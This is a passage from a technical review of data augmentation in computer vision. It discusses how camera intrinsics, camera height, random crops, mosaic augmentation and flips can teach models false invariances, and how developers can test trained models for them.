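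Other networks receive the camera's geometry as an input, for instance the direction in which each pixel points,

((x − c_x)/f, (y − c_y)/f, 1).

Other methods first predict the shape of the scene and then solve for the focal length that best fits it. With any method, the training data still have to cover the cameras the model will be used with. *FoundationGeo* (2026) found that its model was less accurate on test sets with focal lengths of roughly 1,000 to 1,373 pixels, which were scarce in its training data, and added computer-generated images to fill the gap. *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) trained one detector on four focal lengths at once. The detector beat the comparison detectors on focal lengths it hadn't been trained on, although it did worse on those outside the training range than on those within it.

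Depth models still fail on some pictures when given the correct intrinsics. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent depth models on 4,406 pictures of everyday scenes, seven of the models both with and without the true intrinsics. They counted a picture as a failure if fewer than half its pixels had a depth within a factor of 1.25 of the correct one. The lowest failure rate in these 18 tests was 7.7%. In 78.8% of all failures, the shape of the scene was right and only the overall scale was wrong. Knowing the focal length isn't always enough to determine scale, since a blank wall in a photograph could still be 1 m or 5 m away. In pairs of pictures of the same table with and without objects on it, the objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 models.

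### Testing models with digital zoom

Noor and Arifin used zoom to test whether depth models account for the camera. A digital zoom moves nothing in the scene, so the estimated depth of every remaining point should stay the same. They enlarged 800 indoor and outdoor pictures by factors of 1.25 to 3 and fitted the change in estimated depth to

depth after zoom / depth before zoom = s^(−α),

where s is the zoom factor. A model that fully accounts for the zoom has α = 0, and one that treats it as moving closer has α = 1. The last column shows what α implies for a point that the model placed at 20 m before a twofold zoom.

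| Model | Information about the camera | α | 20 m after a twofold zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 (small) | None | 0.95 | 10.4 m |
| MoGe-2 (small) | Estimates the focal length | 0.36 | 15.6 m |
| UniDepthV2 (small) | Estimates the focal length | 0.34 | 15.8 m |
| Depth Pro | Estimates the focal length | 0.31 | 16.1 m |
| Metric3D v2 (small) | Receives the correct intrinsics | −0.07 | 21.0 m |
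| Metric3D v2 (small) | Receives the intrinsics from before the zoom | 0.93 | 10.5 m |

The last two rows show the same network with correct and outdated camera intrinsics. The outdated intrinsics made it almost as unreliable under zoom as a network with no camera information. Intrinsics can easily become outdated in practice, because a cropped photograph may keep the original camera's details in its file.

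After a threefold zoom, the models that estimated the focal length raised their estimates by a factor of only 1.63 to 2.05. Noor and Arifin attribute this underestimate to training with squared error, which favours answers near the average of the training cameras when the evidence in a picture is uncertain. Giving Depth Pro the true focal length reduced its α to −0.03 but raised its typical scale error on unzoomed pictures from 0.136 to 0.189 (on a logarithmic scale). MoGe-2 improved on both measures. A developer who replaces an estimated focal length with the true one should therefore check accuracy on unzoomed pictures too.

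Noor and Arifin interpret Depth Anything V2's high α as a sign that the model relies on apparent size. Zooming enlarges objects, but it also moves tyres and furniture legs away from the horizon by the same factor, so the test can't fully separate size from the position cue that MonoDepth used. Noor and Arifin disclose that AI systems wrote and ran the experiments with limited step-by-step direction, and say that they checked the results themselves.

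They also used zoom as an augmentation, training the small Depth Anything V2 to give zoomed pictures the same depths that the original network gave the unzoomed ones. This reduced α on KITTI from 1.03 to 0.18, but the network had learned to treat blur as a sign of zoom, because enlarged pictures lose detail. Blurring a picture without zooming changed its estimated depths by 29.6%. Adding blurred, unzoomed pictures to the training reduced this to 4.9% and α to 0.05. The training also raised the average error on ordinary KITTI pictures from 13.8% to 17.5% of the true depth. On a dataset not used in this training, α fell only to about 0.4.

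### Cameras at unfamiliar heights

Cameras sit lower on delivery robots than on cars, and higher on lorries. Raising the camera in the earlier example by 0.76 m moves the tyres of a car 19.8 m away from 60 to 88 pixels below the horizon. A network that relied only on vertical position in the image and assumed the old camera height would estimate the car's distance as 13.6 m. If the camera were instead lowered by 0.70 m, the same network would estimate 34.4 m.

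In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested these two changes in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained detectors on 25,000 pictures taken at car height and tested them at several heights on 5,000 pictures from another simulated town. The table shows results for one detector, GUP Net. A predicted box counts as correct if the volume it shares with the true box is at least 70% of the volume the two cover together.

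| Training | AP, camera 0.70 m lower | AP, original height | AP, camera 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original height | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 |
| Original height, with CHARM3R | 19.5 | 55.7 | 27.3 |
| Same height as the test | 71.0 | 53.8 | 62.3 |

The average depth error was much smaller than these scores suggest, at +0.53 m for the lower camera and −0.63 m for the higher one. Under the scoring rule, a 4.5 m long box counts as wrong if it is shifted lengthwise by only 0.8 m. Correcting only the depths raised the AP to 34.8 and 39.0, more than correcting any other single property of the boxes. The errors were in the direction expected of a network that uses position, but far smaller than position alone would produce at 20 m, so GUP Net probably also relied heavily on size or other cues.

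CHARM3R uses the known camera height to calculate a second depth estimate from the ground formula, then averages it with the network's usual estimate. When the camera was higher, the usual estimate was too small, whereas a detector that used only the ground formula overestimated depth by 0.55 m. Averaging the two estimates within one model brought the mean error close to zero.

Kumar and colleagues offer a proof that the ground formula overestimates depth as the camera rises, but it depends on an approximation that isn't safe for changes this large. If the camera rises from C to C + ΔC, the offset below the horizon becomes f(C + ΔC)/Z, and the formula gives

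f(C + ΔC) / [ f(C + ΔC)/Z ] = Z,

which is exactly right. The proof leaves the extra offset out of the denominator. A more likely cause of the measured error is that the network, trained at one height, misjudged where the cars touched the road.

CHARM3R still scored far below detectors trained at the right height. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, says that CHARM3R doesn't fully solve the problem. Another method in the comparison described each pixel's viewing ray to the network, including the camera's position, and scored only 8.4 and 10.1. All its training pictures came from one height, so it had no examples to teach it what a change in camera height meant.

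### Imitating a new viewpoint

Software can simulate a camera that rotates without moving. If K is the camera's intrinsic matrix and R is the rotation, the matrix K R K⁻¹ maps each pixel to its new position, whatever its depth. This is more accurate than a vertical shift, which only approximates a small tilt.

A change in camera position is harder to imitate because nearby objects shift more in the image than distant ones. Raising the example camera by 0.76 m shifts a point at 20 m by 27 pixels and a point at 50 m by 11. Kumar and colleagues tested a method that transforms images from the new height back to the old one as if everything were 50 m away. The AP was 10.7 for the lower camera and 5.5 for the higher one, little different from the results without the transformation. *CoIn3D* (Kuang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead generates new views as part of a method for transferring multi-camera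 detectors to vehicles with different camera positions and lenses.

Road markings are a favourable case because they lie on a nearly flat surface, and one perspective change can map a whole plane correctly from one camera to another. Lian, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection*, used this property to adapt dashcam pictures to a camera mounted on a car door and pointed towards the wheels. They cropped and warped 2,200 pictures from CULane, a large dashcam dataset, and applied the same changes to the lane labels. They then used an image generator to replace the dashcam car's bonnet with road, and pasted in the side of their own car.

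The test set contained 1,081 pictures from the door camera. The table gives the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of detections that are correct) and has a maximum of 1.

| Training pictures | SCNN | UFLDv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original dashcam pictures | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| Cropped dashcam pictures | Not reported | 0.49 |
| Cropped and fully transformed pictures | 0.28 | 0.65 |
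| Fully transformed pictures only | 0.69 | Training failed |

Both networks improved greatly, but under different conditions. UFLDv2 did best with a mixture of transformed and cropped pictures, whereas SCNN's recall with that mixture was only 0.16. Cropping alone accounted for about three quarters of UFLDv2's improvement. The researchers didn't test the warp, the generated road and the pasted car body separately, so it's unclear how much of the remaining gain came from the change of perspective. All the test pictures came from a seven-minute daytime video of one route.

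### Overhead images

A picture taken straight down from a satellite or aircraft has no horizon, and all the ground is at nearly the same distance, so a pixel's row gives no information about depth. Roads, ships and buildings can point in any direction, so rotation is close to a true symmetry and usually gives another plausible picture with the same labels. Quarter-turns also leave no empty corners.

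Overhead images still have some asymmetry. In Europe and North America, midday shadows point roughly north, so a network could use them to find north in an image with the usual map orientation. Rotation removes that cue and makes labels such as "north-facing roof" wrong unless the software changes them too. If a drone camera is tilted forward, its images have a horizon, or at least a near and a far side, and the ground formula applies much as it does to a car's camera.

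Rescaling still needs care in overhead pictures. If each pixel covers 0.5 m of ground, a 4.5 m long car is 9 pixels long. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.25 makes the car just over 11 pixels long, and a model that estimates lengths must learn that each pixel now covers 0.4 m.

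## Cropping, resizing and apparent object size

Rescaling can cause distribution shift even when it leaves the labels correct. An enlarged photograph of a horse still shows a horse, so a classifier's label stays right, although a depth label may not. Developers usually prepare training and test pictures differently, which tends to make the same object look larger in training than in use. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) calculated the size of this mismatch in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* and found a way to reduce it with little compute.

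### How random crops enlarge objects

Classifiers are usually trained on random resized crops. The software picks a random window covering 8% to 100% of the picture's area, then resizes it to a fixed input size, often 224 by 224 pixels. At test time, it resizes the whole picture so that the shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224 by 224. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) notes that the exact settings vary, but that some mismatch between training and test preprocessing is typical.

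Suppose a horse is 200 pixels wide in a photograph of 500 by 500 pixels.

| Preparation | Width of the window in the photograph | Width of the horse in the network's input |
|---|---|---|
| Test, central crop | 438 pixels | 102 pixels |
| Training, whole picture | 500 pixels | 90 pixels |
| Training, half the area | 354 pixels | 127 pixels |
| Training, a quarter of the area | 250 pixels | 179 pixels |
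| Training, 8% of the area | 141 pixels | 317 pixels, so only part of it fits |

If the window covers a share a of the area, the ratio of the two sizes is

size in testing / size in training = √a × 256/224.

The software draws *a*, the fraction of the picture that the window covers, uniformly between 0.08 and 1. The ratio of the horse's apparent size in testing to its apparent size in training therefore averages about 0.81 (Touvron and colleagues round it to 0.80). The horse looks larger in training than in testing when the window covers less than 77% of the picture, which happens about three quarters of the time. These figures assume square pictures and windows, but real windows vary a little in shape.

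The mismatch matters because convolutional networks, the kind used here, have no built-in way to handle changes of scale. They apply the same small filters everywhere in the picture, so they handle a sideways shift in an object's position well, but they have to learn from examples what a larger or smaller horse looks like.

### Testing on larger pictures

Enlarging test objects by a factor of 1.25 would cancel the average mismatch. Zooming in while keeping a 224-pixel crop would cut off more of the scene, so Touvron and colleagues enlarged both the image and the crop. ResNet-50 accepts larger inputs because its pooling step averages over the whole grid of features, which is 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel input and 14 by 14 for a 448-pixel one.

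Averaging over a different number of cells changes the values that reach the classification layer. With 64-pixel inputs, for example, the grid is only 2 by 2, and the share of averages that are exactly zero rises from 0.5% to 29.8%. Larger inputs have the opposite effect. To adapt the network, the researchers fine-tuned only the classification layer and the last batch normalisation, a step that rescales the features before pooling. They used the original training pictures at the new size, prepared in the same way as test pictures.

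The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly.

| Test size in pixels | Trained at 224 | Trained at 224, then fine-tuned | Trained at 128 | Trained at 128, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 65.4 | 67.7 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| 224 | 77.0 | 77.1 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| 288 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 73.8 | 76.6 |
| 384 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 69.6 | 74.8 |
| 448 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 65.8 | 73.0 |

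Larger test pictures alone raised accuracy from 77.0% to 78.4%, and fine-tuning raised the best result to 79.0%. After fine-tuning, the network trained on 128-pixel pictures reached 77.1% at 224 pixels, matching ordinary training at 224 pixels in slightly less time (124 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 134). A much larger network, pretrained by other researchers on 940 million pictures, improved from 85.4% at 224 pixels to 86.4% at 320.

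Apparent size doesn't explain the whole gain. Touvron and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on crops of a fixed size, which should leave objects equally large in training and testing. Its accuracy still rose from 74.6% at 224 pixels to 75.2% at 256, perhaps because larger pictures contain more detail. But this was less than half the gain with random resized crops, and it disappeared at higher resolutions. The experiment also shows why developers keep random resized crops despite the mismatch, since the network trained with them was 2.4 points more accurate at 224 pixels.

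Later recipes often train on smaller pictures from the start. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) followed a torchvision recipe in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, training at 176 pixels and testing at 224. If the test picture is 256 pixels across before the central crop, training at 176 pixels instead of 224 changes the average size ratio from 0.81 to 1.03. The correction depends on both the training and test settings, so a developer who downloads a trained network and prepares pictures differently can bring the mismatch back.

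### Classes that lose accuracy

A small crop can also miss the object that the label names. For example, a crop from a photograph labelled "car" may contain only a wheel, and ImageNet has a separate class for wheels. A network trained on such crops learns to classify ordinary pictures of wheels as cars.

Random cropping can greatly lower accuracy on some classes while raising the average. For *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet while lowering the smallest permitted crop from 100% of the image to 8%, and averaged the results over 20 training runs. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%, and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) found that random resized crops lowered accuracy for 12.3% of classes, with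 a 22-point drop for "cassette player". The researchers saw no pattern in the names of the affected classes.

The losses can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and trained only a new final layer to recognise the 10,000 species classes of iNaturalist. Stronger cropping during the ImageNet training lowered accuracy on one of those classes from 70% to 30%. This is an extreme case picked from thousands, so it shows that large losses are possible but doesn't indicate the typical loss.

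The number of classes that cropping harms seems to depend on the network. In a statistical test at 99% confidence, Balestriero and colleagues found that cropping lowered accuracy for 2.6% of classes with ResNet-50, more than the 1% that chance could produce if cropping had no effect. For two newer designs, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, the figures were 0.7% and 0.0%, which chance could explain. Methods other than augmentation can also affect classes unevenly. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights and does not alter images, harmed 15.3% of classes with ResNet-50.

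### How much of the loss comes from the labels

ImageNet gives each picture one label, even when several would be right. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the cropping experiment and scored the networks with both the original labels and ReaL, a revised set in which human annotators approved every plausible label. An answer counts as correct under ReaL if it matches any of those labels.

The 50 classes that lost most under the original labels dropped by an average of 5 points, but by only 1 point under the ReaL labels. With ReaL, the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. "Barn spider" dropped from 63% to 47% under the original labels, mostly because they counted a defensible answer as a mistake. Under the ReaL labels, it did best with the strongest cropping.

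The remaining losses are real. The researchers excluded animals, whose labels are especially unreliable, and sorted the confusions that became more common with strong cropping.

| Relation between the two classes | Share of confusions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar kinds of object | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Nearly the same meaning | 16% | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" |
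| Unrelated | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

Better labels resolve most confusions between "sunglass" and "sunglasses", but not those between a towel and a pillow. Academic gowns are a mixed case. Strong cropping raised the share of gown pictures that the network classified as "mortarboard" by 18.4 percentage points. Many of those pictures show both a gown and a mortarboard, so either label may be correct. But during training, a crop that contains only the hat keeps the label "academic gown", and a network trained on such crops may predict that label for a picture of a hat alone.

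Balestriero and colleagues had tried unsuccessfully to protect the harmed classes by not cropping their pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that, in the car and wheel example, the misleading crops come from pictures of cars, so leaving the wheel pictures uncropped doesn't remove them. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the classes whose false positives increased most.

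| Smallest training window | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, 50 most affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| 8% for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| 60% for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| 8%, with no random crops for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| 8%, with milder crops for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.7% | 56.3% |

The last policy recovered almost half of what the affected classes had lost and lowered the overall score by 0.1 points. The true benefit may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers chose the classes and crop sizes using the same pictures they used to report the scores. The change also had to come early, because training a finished network for five more epochs (passes through the training set) with milder crops for ten classes did not repair it. As with the mirrored road signs, the overall score alone would not have shown the losses in the affected classes.

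### Mosaics and the last epochs of training

Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, often train on composite pictures. *Class Imbalance in Object Detection* (2024) describes mosaic augmentation, which divides a canvas into four quadrants, puts part of a different training picture in each and moves the boxes to match. The names and positions are normally still right, but no camera records such a scene. A sofa may stand beside a ship, and a mosaic of dashcam pictures can have two horizons, one above the other.

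Mosaic augmentation can help a lot when the objects are small. In *Optimizing Data Augmentation for Real-Time Small UAV Detection* (2026), mosaic alone raised a drone detector's mean average precision from 50.6% to 65.2%. In *Efficient Object Detection of Marine Debris using Pruned YOLO Model* (2025), the score was about 97% with or without mosaic.

The unusual layouts also weaken a model's reliance on context. *Stranger Things* (2026) compared how well models recognise objects among usual and unusual neighbours. In the group of scenes with the largest gap, standard training gave an F1 score of 88.6% with usual neighbours and 48.0% with unusual ones. Mosaic training gave 84.2% and 72.1%. Mosaic training would therefore mostly reduce performance for a camera above a factory line, where the same objects always appear together.

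Many developers switch mosaic off shortly before training ends, so that the network makes its last adjustments on pictures with ordinary layouts. In *YOLOX*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) combined mosaic with MixUp, which blends two pictures as if one were partly transparent, and stopped using both for the last 15 of 300 epochs. Average precision on COCO was 42.0, compared with 39.6 for a detector trained without either. They report no run that kept both to the end, so their results don't show how much switching them off contributed.

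Evidence from classifiers is indirect, because a classifier doesn't have to place boxes. When Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned their 224-pixel network on centrally cropped pictures of the same size, accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, but they changed only the last layers. *GSO-Net* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring hazardous freight transfers, gives more stable box positions as the reason for dropping mosaic in the last 10 of 100 epochs. This is plausible, since the edges of a mosaic's quadrants cut through objects and change the shape of their boxes.

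*Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) still lists mosaic for its detectors and turns it off for the last 10, 8 or 2 epochs, depending on the stage of training. The share of training done without mosaic depends on the length of the schedule. Ten epochs are 4% of the paper's longest schedule, which has 245 epochs, but 25% of a 40-epoch schedule. In *When Bigger is Worse* (2026), which mostly kept the Ultralytics defaults, ten epochs were 20% of training.

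Some developers use less mosaic throughout, or none:

- Ge and colleagues removed MixUp and narrowed the range of mosaic rescaling for their smallest detector, which raised its average precision from 24.0 to 25.3. Their large detector did better with MixUp.
- *YOLO26-RD* (2026), on road damage, halved the probability of mosaic because the quadrants cut off cracks that run across almost the whole picture, which made the box labels unreliable.
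- *Domain-Guided YOLO26 with Composite BCE-Dice-Lovász Loss for Multi-Class Fetal Head Ultrasound Segmentation* (2026) used neither mosaic nor MixUp, on the grounds that joining scans of different patients produces impossible anatomy. All three of its experiments left them out, so it doesn't measure the harm.
- *EdgeYOLO* (2023) changed how the two methods are combined, because the usual combination can leave a picture with labels but no valid object, especially when the original pictures contain few objects.

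Other augmentations can continue after mosaic is switched off. *Numbat* (2026) copies an existing detector's training schedule and lists only mosaic as off for the final ten epochs. It lists horizontal flips with probability 0.5, so any false symmetry from the flips remains until training ends.

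## Testing a trained model for the wrong invariance

After training, a developer can check whether a model has learned a false symmetry. The five tests below are ordered roughly from least to most work. Comparing outputs on mirrored images takes minutes and needs no labels, whereas the last two tests need new training runs or labelled images from every place the model is used. Flip classifiers and the metrics m and t can't replace these tests because they measure a set of images, not a trained model.

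### Choosing the test images

A validation set is a set of labelled images that developers hold back from training to check the model. It usually comes from the same source as the training set, so it has the same traffic side, camera height and proportions of left and right. It can't reveal errors that appear only when these change. For example, a depth network that relies on a fixed horizon will do well on held-out pictures from the same camera.

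Flipping the validation set can hide the fault completely, and it is easy to do by accident when the training and validation sets share preprocessing code. In the earlier road-sign example, 60% of the signs were "keep left" and 40% were "keep right". The table compares a classifier that reads the arrow with a faulty one that always answers "keep left".

| Test images | Reads the arrow | Always answers "keep left" |
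|---|---|---|
| Unflipped | 100% | 60% |
| Half flipped, labels unchanged | 50% | 60% |
| Half flipped, labels swapped | 100% | 50% |

If flipped test images keep their original labels, the faulty classifier gets the higher score. Swapping the labels corrects the ranking but makes the two signs equally common in the test set. Always guessing "keep left" is then no better than guessing at random, which hides the loss on blurred photographs described earlier. Accuracy should therefore be measured on unflipped images that resemble those the model will receive in use.

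### Comparing outputs on an image and its mirror image

The easiest test is to run the model on an image and its flip, adjust the first output for how a flip should change the label, and compare the result with the second output. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It checks a known relation between two outputs, so it works even when nobody knows the correct output for either image. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a typical relation, in which a horizontal flip should not change an image's class. That holds for cats but not for many road signs, so the developer has to choose the relation for each task.

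| Output on the original | Correct output on the mirror image | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | "Cat" | Another class |
| "Keep left" | "Keep right" | "Keep left" again |
| Steering angle of −10° | +10° | −10° again |
| Left wrist in column 100 of 192 | Right wrist in column 91 | Left wrist in column 91 |
| "Speed limit 50" | None, because no such sign exists | The test doesn't apply |

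Some metrics need different relations for different tasks. *Mirror-Fusion Attention for Reflection-Aware Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) uses a metric called Flip-Consistency for several tasks. It counts unchanged findings as agreement for chest X-rays, but matches the left and right landmarks of a face before comparing them. For questions about images, the examples in *SVQA-R1* (2025) pair each flipped image with a changed question and answer.

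The result is hard to interpret if the questions or answers aren't changed to match the flipped images. Liu and colleagues flipped MIRAGE images horizontally or vertically, and a model's accuracy at counting objects in a given position fell from 30.9% to 24.8%. They concluded that the model lacked spatial invariance, but they describe no matching change to the questions or answers. One question asks how many brooms are to the right of some plants. The model answered 1 for the original image and 2 for the flipped one, which would be correct if two brooms were to the left of the plants in the original. Another question asks how many cars a mirror reflects. Flipping the image can't change that number, but the model's answer fell from 2 to 1. The six-point drop may therefore include correct answers that were marked wrong as well as real errors.

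A test that compares numerical outputs also needs a tolerance, since two steering angles rarely match exactly. *DeepTest* (2017), which tests self-driving networks under changed weather, lighting and small geometric distortions, bases its tolerance on the model's errors on the original images.

A large disagreement between a model's predictions for an image and its flip often marks a difficult image rather than a problem with left and right. In *Mirror, mirror on the wall, tell me, is the error small?*, Yang and Patras (2015) tested two pose estimators that they had trained on original and mirrored images. Average accuracy on the two orientations differed by only about one percentage point, but the predicted wrist positions for an image and its flip differed by about 18% of body size in one estimator and 20% in the other, even after the researchers swapped the left and right joints. This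 mirror error had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7 with the true error.

A model may also give the same answer for an image and its mirror image because it defaults to that answer. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about images, partly defaulted to "left". Matching answers of this kind don't show that the model's training included flipped images.

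A model with a harmful symmetry can pass the test perfectly. On the wide, unmarked road discussed earlier, a model trained on random flips may place the car in the middle. It then outputs zero for both the image and its flip, as the label rule requires. The test can show that a model has a symmetry, but the developer must still decide whether the deployment distribution has it.

In animal recognition, it may be a mistake for a model to treat a photograph and its mirror image as the same, because a jaguar's left flank doesn't look like a mirrored right flank. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* measures the similarity a model assigns to a photograph and its mirror image. The score was 0.75 for MiewID, a network trained on wildlife, and 0.997 for the general-purpose network EVA-02. But a method based on hand-designed features scored 1.000, so training with flips isn't necessarily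 the cause of a high score.

### Mirror pairs in the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts how often a model gives each answer for each true class. To look for a false flip symmetry, a developer can start with the cells that link mirror partners. Kirichenko and colleagues define the confusion rate from class k to class l as

CR(k → l) = images of class k that the model labels l / all images of class k.

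Error rates in both directions matter because they can differ sharply. In the road-sign example at a flip probability of 0.5, the model labels 100% of "keep right" signs as "keep left" and makes no errors in the other direction. If the two signs were equally common in training, the model would not be biased toward either sign, and both error rates would be near 50%.

A model's confidence can reveal the fault before any errors appear, as in the road-sign example at q = 0.2. When two mirror-image classes are equally common, confidence in the correct label approaches 1 − q, and the mirror partner receives the rest. Label smoothing, a common training method, also lowers confidence, but it spreads the remainder over all classes. With 43 classes and a smoothing value of 0.1, each wrong class receives about 0.2%, so 20% on the mirror partner suggests the fault rather than label smoothing.

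Blur and ambiguous labels can also make a model confuse mirror partners, so it helps to compare them with a pair of equally similar signs that a flip doesn't exchange, such as "keep right" and "turn right ahead", which both have a white arrow on a blue disc in Germany. For organ outlines, the developer can merge each left-right pair into one class and recalculate the Dice score. If the score rises sharply, the outlines were good but the model had confused the sides.

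### Results with and without test-time flips

The next test compares a model's accuracy with and without test-time augmentation, such as averaging its outputs on an image and its flipped copy.

This comparison can't detect a false symmetry that the model has learned completely, because averaging two outputs that always agree changes nothing. A large drop in accuracy shows that the model responds to orientation, either because it uses a helpful cue or because mirrored images are unfamiliar. *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026) describes both risks: test-time flips may hurt if training didn't include them or if the region of interest is highly asymmetric.

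Overall accuracy can also rise while some correct predictions become wrong. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) averaged a model's predictions over 30 versions of each ImageNet picture, made from two orientations, five crops and three scales. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 71.0%, but a little over a third of the labels that changed became incorrect. Many of these errors came from crops and zooms, which favoured small or off-centre objects, so that a picture labelled "palace" became "dome". In a set of flower photographs, the same augmentations improved accuracy most on roses, which a network can recognise from petal texture, and reduced it most on bougainvilleas, whose small white stamens often fell outside the crop.

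Later studies found much larger losses. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, tested four models on each of three medical datasets, averaging each model's predictions over 50 versions of each image with random flips, rotations, crops and changes of colour or sharpness. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases. ResNet-18 dropped from 87.0% to 55.4% on images of bowel tissue. The only improvement was ResNet-18 on skin lesions, from 74.2% to 75.8%. Medeiros attributes the losses mainly to batch normalisation, whose stored averages came from unaugmented training images. Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because two simple models without it lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells.

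The images were only 28 pixels wide, so a small rotation changed much of the picture, and the models had never trained on augmented images. A tissue sample has no natural left or right, so a false symmetry is an unlikely cause of the damage. The models probably had too little invariance rather than too much. Including the original image reduced the damage when there were few augmented versions, but the benefit faded with ten or more.

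*iStructTab* (2026) reports a similar loss for a model that combines skin photographs with patient data. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 69.0% when the model took a majority vote over five versions of each test case, with random flips, small rotations, brightness changes and noise. The model's prediction changed in at least one version for about 42% of test cases. Neither study tested flips alone, so their losses don't measure the harm from mirroring.

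With suitable training and correctly reversed outputs, the effect can be small. *FleXray* (2026) describes a system for outlining structures in X-rays that averages five networks over 16 versions of each image. Its Dice score was 0.875, compared with 0.866 for one network without test-time augmentation, although it outlined far fewer structures that weren't there. Another option is to remove the left and right labels before averaging. The method in *Automatic segmentation of Organs at Risk in Head and Neck cancer patients* (2024) treats each left-right pair of organs as one class, averages over flipped scans, and then separates the two organs by position.

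An apparent gain in accuracy from test-time flips can also be misleading. In *Barnamala*, Thapa and Karki (2026) trained networks to read handwritten Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Nepali. They left flips out of training because mirrored characters don't belong to the script. Flipping at test time reduced the errors of a group of nine networks from 30 to 28 out of 13,800. But the two most affected networks made 88 and 102 errors with flips, while no individual network had made more than 43 without them. Averaging the group had hidden the damage, and Thapa and Karki rejected the improvement as invalid.

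### Retraining without one transformation

Retraining gives more direct evidence because the developer changes one part of the training and measures the result. The developer trains a model with all the augmentations, then retrains it once per transformation, leaving out only that transformation. Each model should be scored on every class using untransformed deployment images. The ToothFairy2 comparison isolated left-right mirroring in this way, though its test scans came from the same collection as its training scans.

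The runs should use the same seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as a network's initial weights. This removes some chance differences but not all, since a small change early in training can grow, and several seeds are therefore necessary. Thapa and Karki trained a small network five times with guidance from larger networks and five times without it. The guided networks made 34 to 39 errors and the unguided ones 35 to 43. In a single pair of runs, the guided network could have made anywhere from nine fewer errors to four more.

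*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* compared five networks trained with random crops to five trained without them, in all 25 possible pairs. The classes "cassette player" and "palace" did worse with random crops in every pair. A consistent loss can still be small, since "palace" lost only 4.4 points on average, while "missile" lost 11.8 points but did worse in only 88% of pairs. Because the 25 pairs reuse the same ten networks, they provide less evidence than 25 independent experiments would.

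A controlled comparison of jaguar models trained with and without flips found that flips didn't help the models match an animal's two flanks and made them less accurate at matching images of the same flank. The similarity score couldn't show this. In the cow experiment described earlier, flips slightly improved recognition from the other side, so the result for one species doesn't necessarily hold for another.

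Leaving out one transformation can fail to remove its effect when the others combine to reproduce it. For example, without horizontal flips, a vertical flip followed by a half-turn still produces a horizontally flipped image. Removing an augmentation also makes the training data less varied, so the change in accuracy combines the gain from removing a false symmetry with the loss from reduced variety.

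### How many test images a comparison needs

Suppose a class has 200 test images. A model trained without flips classifies 90% of them correctly, and one trained with flips gets 86%. If each model had its own independent set of 200 images, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 200) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −2.4 to 10.4 points, so the data don't establish which model is better. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size would take about 1,030 images per model.

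Testing both models on the same 200 images can give a clearer answer. They classify 180 and 172 images correctly, and only the images on which they disagree affect the gap. Let b be the number that only the model without flips gets right, and c the number that only the other model gets right. Then b − c = 8, and for n images the standard error of the gap is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

The exact McNemar test treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss. Its p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if neither model is better.

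| Only the model without flips is right (b) | Only the model with flips is right (c) | Standard error, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 12 | 2.8 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 17 | 3.2 | 0.28 |

The last row is roughly what we would expect if the models' errors were unrelated, in which case pairing adds almost nothing. Models with similar training usually fail on many of the same images, so the upper rows are more likely. The same four-point gap can therefore be convincing or inconclusive, and readers can't tell which from the two accuracies alone.

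In the Devanagari test, Thapa and Karki compared their nine-network group with an earlier network that made 40 errors. The p-value was 0.0755 without test-time flips and 0.029 with them. These values fit disagreements of 18 to 8 and 19 to 7, so a net change of two images moved the result across the usual threshold of 0.05.

A paired test doesn't account for differences between training runs, and measuring those requires training with more seeds. The test also assumes that the images are independent. If 200 frames come from five drives, neighbouring frames repeat much of the same information, so the analysis should treat each drive as a unit. Testing many classes creates false positives. With 43 classes and a significance threshold of 0.05, about two could appear to differ by chance.

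### Splitting results by country, camera or side

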